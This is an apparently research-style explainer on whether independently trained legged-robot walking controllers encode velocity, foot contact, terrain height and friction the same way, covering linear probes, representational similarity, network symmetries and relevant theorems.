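# Do Independently Trained Walking Controllers Encode the Same Physical Variables?

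## Walking controllers, their internal activity and linear probes

A legged robot moves by pushing on the ground with its feet, and its controller chooses new commands for every joint many times a second. In much current work the controller is a neural network, called a locomotion policy, that takes sensor readings as input and returns joint commands. The network's weights start as random numbers, and a training procedure adjusts them in simulation until the robot walks.

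Suppose an engineer trains two such policies for the same four-legged robot and changes only the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the chance events of training. Both policies walk equally well and follow a command to go forward at 1 m/s, although the robot has no sensor that measures its body's speed over the ground. Does each network contain an estimate of body velocity among its hidden activations, the numbers its inner layers compute at one time step? If so, is the estimate the same in both? The same questions apply to foot contact, terrain height and friction.

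If independently trained controllers encode friction in a common form, a monitor that reads friction from one controller and warns of slippery ground might work on the next one with little refitting. Otherwise, engineers have to rebuild the monitor after every training run.

### Training a policy in simulation

The controllers are trained by reinforcement learning. At each time step the policy receives an observation, outputs an action and collects a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to favor actions that raise the expected sum of future rewards. According to Sanghvi (2022), in *Recent Approaches for Perceptive Legged Locomotion*, engineers generally avoid training on a real robot because it takes far too many samples and because a policy that tries random actions falls over, hits things and pushes joints past their limits.

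Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated thousands of quadrupeds at once on a single graphics processor. They trained a policy for flat ground in under four minutes and one for uneven ground in twenty. Each simulated robot gets a random velocity command and a patch of terrain, such as a slope or a staircase. The reward is a weighted sum of nine terms, of which the main ones reward following the command and others penalize joint torque, joint acceleration and collisions. The algorithm, proximal policy optimization, alternates between collecting a batch of experience with the current weights and updating the weights on that batch. A second network, the critic, learns to predict future reward, which makes the updates more stable. The critic is needed only during training.

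The policy outputs a target angle for each joint, and a simple feedback controller converts the difference between the target and actual angles into motor torque. *SleepWalking* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same type of set-up, with 4,096 robots in parallel, a physics step of 5 ms, a new command every 20 ms and episodes of 20 s, so a full episode contains 1,000 decisions.

A simulator never matches the real robot exactly, so engineers vary the simulated physics during training, a practice called domain randomization. Rudin and colleagues drew a friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25 for each robot and pushed the robots every ten seconds. Pan and colleagues scaled the mass of each link by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2 and joint friction by a factor between 0.1 and 10. Randomization can make it useful for a policy to distinguish one condition from another. It also gives researchers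 the variation they need to fit a readout for a quantity such as friction. It doesn't guarantee that the policy forms an internal estimate, because one cautious gait may work over the whole range.

### What a blind policy has to infer

Rudin and colleagues gave their policy the body's velocity and 108 terrain heights as inputs. Asking whether such a policy encodes velocity is nearly trivial, because velocity is one of its inputs. The question is harder for a blind policy, which has no cameras or terrain scans and relies on proprioception, the robot's sensing of its own joints, orientation and rotation. The policies of Pan and colleagues receive the body's turning rate, the direction of gravity, the velocity command, joint positions and speeds, and the previous action. They also receive a two-number clock signal for the gait, so they already have the intended timing of their footsteps as an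 input.

In an example from Pan and colleagues, a leg can be in nearly the same configuration just before its foot lands on flat ground, the edge of a stair or an irregular foothold. These call for different responses, but a single observation isn't enough to determine which one the robot faces. This problem is called partial observability, and the usual remedy is to let the policy use its recent history of observations and actions.

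The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory sets out the physics that makes inference possible in *Physical AI* (2026). Joint encoders measure joint angles, and an inertial sensor on the trunk measures turning rate and acceleration. Neither measures velocity over the ground. But a foot that sticks to stationary ground has zero velocity, and that fixes the velocity of the body above it:

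$$v = -\left(J(q)\,\dot q + \omega \times p(q)\right)$$

Here $q$ and $\dot q$ are the joint angles and speeds of the standing leg, $\omega$ is the body's turning rate, $p(q)$ is the foot's position relative to the body, and the matrix $J(q)$ converts joint speeds into foot speed. If a foot is known to be planted, one observation is enough to evaluate the formula. Earlier observations matter because the planted feet must first be identified, and because the formula fails whenever a foot slips or all feet are in the air. The right-hand side multiplies functions of the joint angles by joint speeds, so a weighted sum of the raw sensor readings can only approximate it.

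Contact leaves its own traces. Ji, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator*, point out that joint position errors indicate it, as one would expect of a leg that presses on the ground and stops short of its target angle. The slope of the terrain then follows from the contacts, the body's orientation and the joint positions. Friction is the least accessible. A foot holds as long as

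$$\lVert f_t\rVert \le \mu f_n,$$

where $f_t$ is the force along the surface, $f_n$ the force pressing into it and $\mu$ the friction coefficient. A foot that holds shows only that $\mu$ is at least the ratio of the two forces, so a robot that treads gently on ice and on rubber may produce much the same history on both. Some differences in the world simply leave no mark in the sensor record, and no network can recover them.

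Designers give controllers past readings in different ways. A feedforward network computes its output from the current input alone, so they add past readings to that input. The policy in *LocoWM* (2026), which controls a quadruped with wheels on its legs, receives the last six steps, about a tenth of a second. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one step to the next. Pan and colleagues use a common type, the LSTM, with 256 units. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) uses a temporal convolutional network, which processes an extended stretch of history at once. Ji and colleagues tried both LSTM and feedforward policies and found no meaningful difference in performance. The two kinds may still differ a good deal internally, since a recurrent state can hold evidence from a stumble that happened several seconds ago, too early to appear in a short window.

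The simulator has exact values for everything the robot cannot measure. Values that are used in training but never given to the deployed policy are called privileged information. *LocoWM* gives the body's velocity and a scan of about 187 terrain heights to the critic alone. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* first trains a teacher policy that receives the true terrain and contacts, then uses it to guide the training of a student that has only the robot's real sensors. Ji and colleagues trained a separate estimator network to match the simulator's velocity, foot height and contact probability, and fed its outputs to the policy. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) still uses this method to estimate the same quantities. Other controllers use an adaptation module, which estimates a short latent vector describing the environment.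 Pan and colleagues train the policy so that a second network can reconstruct velocity and terrain from the policy's own hidden layer, then discard that network after training.

These choices affect what we can conclude from a later finding. Finding a velocity estimate inside the network confirms that training worked if the training objective required one. If the network was trained only with a reward, the same finding shows something about what walking requires, or at least about what this kind of training tends to produce.

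### Four quantities and how a simulator logs them

Foot contact is whether each foot is touching the ground at a given instant. *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes a widely used simulator whose contact sensor reports the net normal force on each foot, in newtons. A researcher who wants a yes-or-no label picks a force threshold. According to Isaac Lab's source code for the sensor, the reported force excludes the sideways force from friction. The code also defines timers that record, in seconds, how long a foot has been down or up. Researchers can use these to compute the contact phase, which is how far a foot has progressed through its cycle of standing (stance) and moving through the air (swing). For instance, phase during stance can be the time since touchdown divided by the full length of that stance. That length is known only once the foot lifts, so this phase has to be computed afterwards from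 the log. A second simulator, mjlab, offers similar records according to its *Sensors* page, but lets users choose the coordinate frame of the force, so two laboratories can log different quantities under the name "contact force".

Body velocity here means the linear velocity of the robot's trunk in metres per second, with three components along the robot's own axes. Isaac Lab's reference page for *isaaclab.envs.mdp* lists both this version and one along the fixed axes of the simulated world. We use the robot's axes because inertial and joint sensors cannot supply an absolute heading, so a blind policy cannot determine whether the robot is moving north or east. Failing to read velocity along the world's axes from the policy's activations would therefore be weak evidence that it does not track its own speed.

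To measure terrain height, the simulator casts a grid of rays at the ground around the robot and records a vertical distance in metres for each ray. Isaac Lab measures this distance from the sensor and subtracts an offset, 0.5 m by default. Because the sensor is mounted on the robot, the readings change as the body rises and falls, even on flat ground. An accurate prediction of the raw scan on flat ground would therefore reflect body height, and only data from uneven ground can test whether the controller encodes terrain height.

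Friction is the dimensionless coefficient $\mu$ from the inequality above. It is set in the simulator, so it doesn't need to be measured. There are two such settings, one for a foot at rest and one for a foot already sliding, and a study has to specify which one "friction" refers to. Pan and colleagues drew the first from the range 0.7 to 1.2 and the second from 0.5 to 0.8.

The four quantities change at different rates. Contact and velocity vary within a single stride. Terrain height changes as the robot advances, and on stairs it changes with nearly every step. Friction usually stays fixed for a whole episode or longer. Ji and colleagues redraw it at the start of each episode or training iteration, and Isaac Lab's documentation recommends assigning it once, when the simulation is set up. A hundred robots walking for 20 s each therefore give 100,000 rows of velocity data but only a hundred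 friction values, each repeated a thousand times.

### Fitting a linear probe

A linear probe is a linear regression, or a linear classifier for yes-or-no targets such as contact, that predicts a known quantity from a network's hidden activations. To collect data for the probe, the researcher freezes the weights of a trained policy and has it walk in simulation. At every step $i$, the researcher records the activation vector $h_i$ of one chosen layer and the true value $y_i$ from the simulator. Both must refer to the same instant. Isaac Lab resets fallen robots near the end of each simulation step and then computes the next observation, so careless logging can pair the last activations of one episode with the first state of another.

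The researcher next fits a weight matrix $W$ and an intercept $b$ by ridge regression:

$$\min_{W,\,b}\;\sum_{i}\lVert y_i - W^\top h_i - b\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

The first term is ordinary squared error. The second penalizes large weights, which would otherwise appear because many hidden units carry nearly the same signal. If $H$ and $Y$ stack the activations and targets with their means subtracted, the solution is $W = (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1}H^\top Y$, which requires no iterative training. The probe can rescale and add the layer's activations but cannot multiply them together. Pan and colleagues fitted a separate probe of this kind to each of three successive layers of their policy, the last directly before the action output.

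Scoring uses data the probe has not been fitted to:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the prediction and $\bar y$ the mean of the test data. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the mean every time; a bad probe can fall below 0. Since the denominator is the spread of the target, equal errors can earn unequal scores. A probe with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.1 in friction would score about 0.67 over the range Ji and colleagues used, 0.4 to 1.0, and about 0.79 over the wider range of Rudin and colleagues.

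The held-out data should come from simulated robots that are not in the training data. Pan and colleagues kept their training and evaluation environments disjoint. This is essential for friction, because if rows from one robot fall on both sides of the split, the probe can learn to recognize that robot by its mass or motors and return the matching friction value. If a probe predicts well on properly held-out data, the quantity is decodable, but the policy may not use it, and training may not have put it there. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) found near-perfect probe scores in untrained networks that were wide enough.

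### Independent in seed, body or observation space

Two policies count as independently trained if they started from separate initial weights and share no parameters. They can otherwise differ slightly or substantially.

When two controllers differ only in their training seed, their inputs have the same meaning and order, and their layers have the same width. A researcher can therefore run one recording of sensor readings through both networks and compare activations row by row. The recording includes the previous actions of whichever policy was walking at the time, so those inputs differ slightly from the ones the other network would have produced. Roboticists often train several seeds, but mainly to check performance. Rudin and colleagues, for example, report the average and spread of reward over five runs but do not examine the networks' internal activity.

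Controllers for different robot bodies no longer share the same input. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) lists 235 input numbers for several quadrupeds with 12 joints and 256 for the H1 humanoid, which has 19. The entries for velocity, gravity, command and terrain are the same in both lists. The extra 21 come from the humanoid's seven additional joints, each with a position, a speed and a previous action. A recording from one robot therefore cannot be used as input to the other's policy. Contact, as a probe target, also changes from four labels on a quadruped to two on a biped, while friction remains a single number with the same meaning for both.

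Policies can also share a body but receive different inputs. For their humanoid, Pan and colleagues trained a blind policy with 50 inputs and, for comparison, one with the same 50 plus 54 terrain heights. If terrain could be decoded from both, the second network might only be passing its input along, whereas the first would have had to infer the terrain from sensor readings of its own footsteps. In practice, differences in body and input tend to occur together, because a new body nearly always comes with a new list of observations.

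## What it means for two policies to encode the same variable

Suppose a linear probe recovers body velocity almost perfectly from each of two independently trained policies. Saying that both networks encode velocity could then mean at least four different things, and each claim needs its own evidence.

The weakest is that velocity is decodable in both. Each network has its own probe, and nothing in the test connects the two.

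Two networks share a geometry if they arrange the same situations in similar ways. To test this, a researcher runs both on the same $n$ recorded states and, within each network, takes the inner product of every pair of activation vectors. This gives each network an $n \times n$ representational similarity matrix, and the two matrices can be compared even if the layers differ in width. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) summarizes the comparison as a score between 0 and 1. Because the score describes the whole layer, it can be high even if the networks represent a minor quantity such as friction quite differently.

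Probe transfer is closer to what an engineer with a friction monitor needs. The researcher fits an alignment map, usually a linear transformation from network B's activations to network A's, and applies A's probe, unchanged, to B's mapped activations. The researcher should fit the map without labels for the probed quantity. Otherwise the map can learn to decode the quantity from B's activations, as B's own probe would, and transfer succeeds for any two networks in which the quantity is decodable.

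The most demanding claim is that velocity has the same causal role in both networks, so that changing the velocity estimate changes the action in the same way. The usual test is an interchange intervention. A researcher runs a network in two situations, copies the part of the activations that supposedly holds velocity from one run into the other, and checks whether the action shifts as it would if only velocity had changed. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes the standard score, interchange intervention accuracy, which is 1 when every swap has the predicted effect. Velocity may be held in combinations of units rather than in individual ones. Distributed alignment search, the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), uses gradient descent to find a rotation of the activations after which a block of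 coordinates has the variable's causal role. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) extends the idea to several networks by fitting an invertible map for each one and swapping the mapped coordinates between networks as well as within them.

The claims get harder to establish in roughly this order, but a later claim doesn't always imply the earlier ones. A network with just two hidden units can show why.

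### Why hidden coordinates are arbitrary

Take a policy with a linear hidden layer, so that the activations are $h = W_1x$ and the action is $a = W_2h$. Choose any invertible matrix $Q$ and build a second policy with weights $QW_1$ and $W_2Q^{-1}$. Its activations and action are

$$h' = QW_1x = Qh, \qquad a' = W_2Q^{-1}QW_1x = W_2W_1x = a.$$

The two policies return identical commands for every possible observation, so no test of walking can distinguish them. Their hidden activations, $h$ and $h' = Qh$, can still look entirely different. The same variables can be decoded from both, because if the weights $w$ give velocity from $h$, then $(Q^{-1})^\top w$ gives exactly the same value from $h'$.

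For example, suppose the hidden layer holds forward velocity and ground slope, $h = (v, s)$, and the action is the single number $2v - s$. The readout weights are then $(2, -1)$. Rotating the activations by 90 degrees gives $(-s, v)$. The readout that undoes the rotation is $(1, 2)$, since $1\cdot(-s) + 2\cdot v = 2v - s$. At $v = 0.8$ and $s = 0.1$, the original network has activations $(0.8, 0.1)$, the rotated one has $(-0.1, 0.8)$, and both output 1.5.

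A probe for $v$ has weights $(1, 0)$ in the original network and $(0, 1)$ in the rotated one. Both probes are perfect, yet the cosine between them is 0, as it would be for two unrelated directions. The original probe, applied directly to the rotated network, outputs −0.1 m/s for a robot moving at 0.8 m/s. These networks still satisfy all four claims. Rotation preserves every inner product, so the geometry is identical, and the reverse rotation serves as the alignment map. The causal test also works, since overwriting velocity with 0.3 in either network, using whichever coordinate holds it, lowers the action from 1.5 to 0.5. A low cosine between probes from two separately trained networks is therefore no evidence that the networks encode a variable differently.

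Two networks can share a causal variable without sharing a geometry if the activations are squeezed instead of rotated. Let $Q$ multiply velocity by 0.01, so the activations are $(0.01v, s)$ and the readout is $(200, -1)$. The action is still $2v - s$, velocity is still perfectly decodable, and overwriting it still has the right effect. But a difference of 1 m/s now moves the activations by only 0.01. If $v$ and $s$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, linear CKA is 0.71 for this pair of networks and 1 for the rotated pair.

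Conversely, a network with activations $(v, s)$ and readout $(0, -1)$ matches the original on decodability, geometry and probe transfer, but its action does not depend on velocity.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every optimal setting of the weights in a two-layer linear network and found that the hidden activations can take almost any arrangement, including the shape of an elephant. When they used linear regression to predict one network's activations from another's, success depended mainly on the kind of solution each network had, and much less on whether the two computed the same function.

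They also found a condition that does pin down the geometry. Small random errors in the weights cost a linear network an amount that grows, once the noise is suitably scaled, with

$$\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2,$$

where $X$ stacks the training inputs. Squeezing velocity in the example raises the second term from 5 to 40,001, so a network under pressure to tolerate such errors would avoid it. All the solutions that minimize this cost have the same representational similarity matrix and differ only by rotations and reflections. Tolerance of noise in the inputs has no such effect, nor does low error on new data. Domain randomization perturbs the robot and the ground, not the weights, so on this analysis it gives no particular reason to expect matching geometry across seeds. A training procedure that favors small weights might. The proof covers only linear networks fitted to fixed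 targets, although Braun and colleagues saw similar behavior in a nonlinear classifier of handwritten digits.

### What nonlinear units restrict

Most layers in a locomotion policy apply a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each unit separately. A change of coordinates after $\sigma$ is then possible only if the network can produce it by changing the weights before $\sigma$. For a given $Q$, there must be a matrix $A$ such that

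$$Q\,\sigma(z) = \sigma(Az) \quad \text{for every } z.$$

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which matrices pass this test for several common functions. With no nonlinearity, any invertible matrix passes. With sigmoid units, only permutations pass, which reorder the units. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, allows permutations combined with positive rescaling of each unit. The 90-degree rotation is impossible in a ReLU layer because it would require a unit to output $-s$, and a ReLU unit can't output a negative number.

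Pan and colleagues use exponential linear units (ELUs), which return $x$ for positive inputs and $e^x - 1$ for negative ones. Godfrey and colleagues don't list ELUs among their functions, but a short calculation shows that ELUs can't be rescaled exactly. Multiplying the input by $\alpha > 0$ multiplies positive outputs by $\alpha$, but it changes negative outputs from $e^x - 1$ to $e^{\alpha x} - 1$, which equals $\alpha(e^x - 1)$ for all negative $x$ only if $\alpha = 1$. Permutation is therefore the only ReLU symmetry that an ELU layer keeps.

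Godfrey and colleagues tested the idea on a small image classifier. They transformed the weights of one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers. A permitted transformation reduced accuracy far less than a random rotation, which the later layers could not fully undo.

Two ELU policies trained from different seeds need not match unit for unit, even after reordering, because the symmetries give only some of the exact copies of one network, and training from a new seed may not produce a copy. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another. A connection limited to permutations and positive rescaling lost less than about 10% accuracy at most layers, but an unrestricted linear connection did clearly better, so the units of one network were not just a reshuffled version of the other's.

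Nonlinear networks also allow changes that no invertible matrix describes. Braun and colleagues list two: adding a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero, and duplicating a unit while halving the outgoing weights of both copies. Either one changes the layer's geometry but not the network's output. They also reshaped the activations of a 1,024-unit ReLU network into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label on the training set.

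A researcher comparing policies has to decide which of these differences to count. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of comparison measures, includes the ReLU group among the sets of transformations that a measure can be designed to ignore. A measure that ignores only permutations would rate the two-unit network and its rotated twin as different. One that ignores all invertible linear maps would rate the squeezed network as identical to the original, even though velocity barely affects the squeezed network's geometry.

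### The variable itself can differ between bodies

So far $v$ has meant the same thing in both networks. Between bodies this can fail before any question about activations comes up.

Take a humanoid with legs 0.9 m long and a quadruped with legs 0.3 m long. A speed of 1.0 m/s is a stroll for the humanoid and a brisk pace for the quadruped. Researchers who study animal movement compare walkers of different sizes by the Froude number,

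$$\mathrm{Fr} = \frac{v^2}{gL},$$

where $g$ is gravitational acceleration and $L$ is leg length. The humanoid at 1.0 m/s has a Froude number of about 0.11. The quadruped reaches the same number at $\sqrt{0.3/0.9} \approx 0.58$ m/s. So "the same speed" could mean equal metres per second, or equal speed relative to leg length, $v/\sqrt{gL}$.

Within one body, speed in metres per second and leg-scaled speed differ by a constant factor, and a linear probe can achieve the same $R^2$ on either. Probing a policy for a single robot therefore can't show which one it encodes. The distinction matters when comparing bodies. Suppose both networks represent leg-scaled speed and an alignment map lines them up correctly. The humanoid's probe, fitted in metres per second, then returns 1.0 when the quadruped walks at 0.58 m/s, and all its readings are too high by a factor of 1.73. If the quadruped's speeds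 are spread evenly between 0 and 1 m/s, $R^2$ is −1.14, worse than guessing the mean, even though the predictions correlate perfectly with the true speeds. A transfer study has to specify whether it refits the scale, because otherwise a difference in units may look like a failure to share the variable.

The same ambiguity arises when the researcher fits the alignment map, because the fit needs pairs of matching states. Pairing the humanoid at 1.0 m/s with the quadruped at 1.0 m/s makes the map match absolute speeds, while pairing it with the quadruped at 0.58 m/s makes the map match scaled speeds. The physics of stepping is a reason to match scaled speeds, but the velocity command and the reward for following it are usually in metres per second, which is a reason to match absolute speeds.

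Forces need similar treatment. A contact force of 60 N is about half the weight of a 12 kg robot and about a tenth of the weight of a 60 kg one. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) trains one predictive model for a range of quadrupeds. It describes each body partly by quantities chosen to be comparable across sizes, including the ratio of hip spacings, the logarithm of total mass, the trunk's share of that mass, and motor torque relative to body weight. The description assumes four legs with three segments each, so it would need changes to cover a humanoid.

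Contact phase raises a different problem because bipeds and quadrupeds have different numbers of feet. A walking biped's legs are about half a cycle apart, so a single phase $\varphi$ describes both feet. A single phase also describes a trotting quadruped, whose diagonal pairs of legs alternate half a cycle apart. The two phases correspond, up to the choice of which foot starts the cycle. Because phase returns to 0 when it reaches 1, a probe should predict the point $(\cos 2\pi\varphi, \sin 2\pi\varphi)$ rather than $\varphi$ itself. If a researcher picks the opposite foot on one robot, its phase shifts by half a cycle and both probe targets change sign.

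In a slow four-beat walk, however, the feet land about a quarter of a cycle apart, so two of them land at points in the cycle when neither of the biped's feet does. The networks might still share an overall clock, but a claim that they share "contact phase" foot by foot has no clear meaning.

Terrain height depends on the frame of reference. On a staircase, height in the world frame increases with each stair, while height measured from the robot's body roughly repeats with every step. A blind policy can't be expected to supply the world-frame version, just as it can't be expected to supply velocity along the world's axes. The researcher also has to specify how the body frame is oriented. If its axes tilt with the trunk, a forward pitch of 0.2 radians shifts the apparent height of flat ground half a metre ahead by about 10 cm, as much as a real step. The trunks of two robots also ride at different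 heights, so flat ground gives different readings until the researcher subtracts each robot's standing height. As with speed, the researcher must then decide whether to divide by leg length, since a 10 cm step is a ninth of the humanoid's leg and a third of the quadruped's.

### Does good control force shared variables?

The two-unit network gives some reason to doubt that any controller good enough to walk must track velocity, contact and the rest, so we can't skip these comparisons by assuming it does. The network's action depends only on the combination $2v - s$. In the analysis by Braun and colleagues, the solution that best tolerates weight errors keeps only that number, so neither velocity nor slope can be recovered exactly. A linear probe would still score $R^2 = 0.8$ for velocity, if the two inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, because velocity accounts for most of the combination's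 variance. A real policy sets a dozen or more joint targets and has to prepare for later steps, so it needs many such combinations, but velocity in metres per second need not be one of them.

Pan and colleagues prove a result that links internal information to performance. Let $Y$ be the privileged quantities their training uses (body velocity, a noise-free observation and a terrain scan), and let $\varepsilon$ be the average squared error, suitably weighted, with which a decoder reconstructs $Y$ from the policy's hidden activations. Compare a policy $\pi^+$ that receives the true $Y$ with a policy $\tilde\pi$ that applies the same rule to the reconstruction. Their expected returns satisfy

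$$\lvert J(\pi^+) - J(\tilde\pi)\rvert \;\le\; \frac{2\,r_{\max}L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{C\varepsilon}.$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value of the reward per step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The constant $L$ (no longer leg length) limits how sharply the privileged policy's action distribution can change with $Y$. The constant $C$ limits how much more often any situation can occur under the privileged policy than in the data used to measure the reconstruction error.

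In the proof, the constant $C$ converts the reconstruction error on the training data into an error on the states that $\pi^+$ visits. $L$ converts that error into a difference between the two policies' action distributions, and a standard lemma converts this difference into lost reward over time. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because a wrong action can affect all later rewards, and the other because wrong actions can occur at every step.

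These two factors make the bound very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and every other constant equal to 1, the right-hand side is $2 \times 10{,}000 \times 0.1 = 2{,}000$. But rewards between −1 and 1 give returns between −100 and 100, so no two policies can differ by more than 200. The bound excludes nothing unless $\varepsilon$ is below 0.0001, which for a single target with unit variance means an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Pan and colleagues' probes for true velocity and terrain score well below that. The bound does show that, for privileged policies that meet the conditions, the gap shrinks to zero as reconstruction becomes perfect.

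The theorem shows that recoverable information is enough for a history-based policy to come close to a privileged one, but not that a policy with high return must contain such information. Pan and colleagues add that the result concerns the representation as a whole and doesn't imply separate coordinates for separate physical quantities. It also concerns the best policy available in a class, which training may not find. When they removed both the robot-state and the terrain targets from training, return, terrain progress and velocity tracking all dropped, which is evidence that the information is useful but not that it is necessary.

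### What the world-model theorems require

A theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, does run from performance to knowledge. It assumes an environment with finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions, in which every state is reachable from every other. The agent observes the state fully, acts deterministically and takes a goal as input. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, with $n > 1$, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent must succeed with at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable probability. Its policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with error

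$$\lvert \hat P - P\rvert \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$, $n = 51$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.105.

The estimate comes from giving the agent either-or goals. The agent must attempt the same action in the same state many times, and can succeed either by seeing a certain outcome at most $k$ times or by seeing it more than $k$ times. Its first action commits it to one of the two. A competent agent picks the more likely alternative, so the value of $k$ at which its choice switches shows roughly how often the outcome occurs. In tests on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with low average error even from agents that failed completely on some goals. They also proved that if an agent is optimal only for goals decided by the next state, its policy contains no information about the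 probabilities.

A single walking task does not meet these assumptions. A legged robot's state is continuous and only partly observed, and a fallen robot may be unable to get up, which would make some states unreachable from others. More importantly, the assumptions require an agent that can handle a large family of goals. A velocity command is a kind of goal, but no such command requires the robot to choose between multi-step outcomes, so we cannot use those choices to probe the policy.

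Even if the assumptions held, the conclusion would be about behavior, because the procedure recovers the model from the agent's actions under different goals, not from its activations. Two networks related by the matrix $Q$ have identical policies, so no theorem that starts from the policy alone can establish a shared geometry or identify which direction in a hidden layer represents velocity.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act randomly and see only part of the state, provided $\delta$ is below one half. The extension relies on goals that refer to the true underlying states, so the agent may achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that an agent whose goals refer only to its own observations can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

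Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, comes closest to the situation of a blind robot. The agent bets on whether some event will follow a prescribed series of actions, and its regret is the share of achievable success that it gives up on average. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but one makes the event likely and the other makes it unlikely. A leg about to land on flat ground or on the edge of a stair is a natural example. If the agent's memory is the same after both, it must place the same bet on both and will often be wrong. When the two probabilities lie at least $m$ above and below one half, and a share $q$ of the tested cases have this form, the average regret is at least

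$$\frac{2m}{1+2m}\,q.$$

With $m = 0.25$ and $q = 0.2$, this comes to about 0.067. An agent with lower regret must have a memory that separates at least some of those histories.

This result proves necessity only for distinctions that the task tests. A policy that can use one cautious gait on every training surface need not distinguish high friction from low. Because walking is not a betting game, the theorem applies to a walking policy only to the extent that its reward depends on telling such histories apart.

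Nayebi also shows that two agents' memories are invertible recodings of each other if both agents' regret approaches zero on the same family of tests, the tests cover every relevant distinction, and neither memory keeps any other distinction. Two seeds of one policy could in principle meet these conditions, although networks with hundreds of hidden units have plenty of room for extra distinctions. The recoding can be any invertible function, including one too nonlinear for any linear alignment map to capture. The result doesn't apply directly to a humanoid and a quadruped, because it compares memories of the same histories, and the two robots share none.

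## What a high probe score does and does not show

None of these theorems guarantees that a walking policy encodes velocity or friction in its activations, so researchers have to test for this, usually with a linear probe. A high probe score may reflect what the policy learned, but it may also come from the policy's inputs, the regularity of walking, the way the researcher split the data, or the number of hidden units.

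### Decoding from a network that learned nothing

A hidden unit with random weights computes an arbitrary curved function of its inputs. A few hundred such units compute a few hundred different functions, and a probe can take any weighted sum of them. If the target is a reasonably smooth function of the input, one of these sums will come close to it, even if the network is untrained.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, turn this into a proposition. Let $\psi_\omega(x)$ be the output of a random unit with parameters $\omega$, never larger than $K$ in size. Suppose each of $k$ targets can be written as an average over all possible units,

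$$z(x) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\left[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)\right], \qquad \mathbb{E}_\omega\left[\beta(\omega)^2\right] \le B^2.$$

A layer of $d$ random units is a sample from that population. If the probe gives unit $i$ the weight $\beta(\omega_i)/d$, its prediction is the mean of $d$ independent draws whose expected value is the target, so the expected squared error is at most $K^2B^2/d$. Summing over the targets and applying Markov's inequality gives a sufficient width. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the total squared error is at most $\epsilon$ once

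$$d \ge \frac{kK^2B^2}{\epsilon\,\delta}.$$

For one target with unit variance, $K = 1$, $B^2 = 2$ and $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$, 200 units are enough for an $R^2$ of 0.9. Targets with abrupt changes, such as the height profile of a stair edge, have a larger $B$ and need more units. The target also has to be a function of the input, so friction does not qualify when the sensor readings contain no information about it.

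Body velocity often meets the condition. The formula for calculating it from a planted leg is smooth, so a wide random layer can supply the products of readings that a weighted sum of the raw readings lacks.

Kutluozen and colleagues used a simulation to test how wide an untrained network must be for a linear probe to recover two latent variables. They drew the variables uniformly from a square, passed them through 256 fixed random cosines and then through a two-layer ReLU network, and varied the network's width from 4 to 1,024. They left some networks untrained and trained others to report the two variables through a linear readout. The untrained networks' $R^2$ rose smoothly with width and was close to 1 at about 100 units. The layers that Pan and colleagues probed in their walking policy have 128 or 256 units. Walking involves more than two variables, so the width at which random units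 suffice will be different, but policy layers are wide enough that their probe scores need to be checked against those of untrained networks.

### Reverse R² and two other diagnostics

The simulation also shows what the ordinary, or forward, probe score misses. Kutluozen and colleagues turned the regression round and predicted the activations from the known variables:

$$R^2_{\mathrm{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert h_i - Wy_i - b\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

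with $W$ and $b$ fitted by least squares. This reverse $R^2$ is the share of the layer's total variance that is linear in the variables. At width 1,024, networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reached 0.9935. Networks trained without it reached 0.7841, and untrained networks levelled off near 0.2. The forward $R^2$ was 1.000 for both kinds of trained network.

The proposed explanation for the effect of weight decay is that a readout needs large weights to extract a variable from a direction with little variance, so penalizing those weights pushes the variable into directions with more variance. The squeezed network from the previous section, with activations $(0.01v, s)$, needed a readout weight of 200 for the same reason. Its forward $R^2$ for velocity is 1 and its reverse $R^2$ is about 0.0001.

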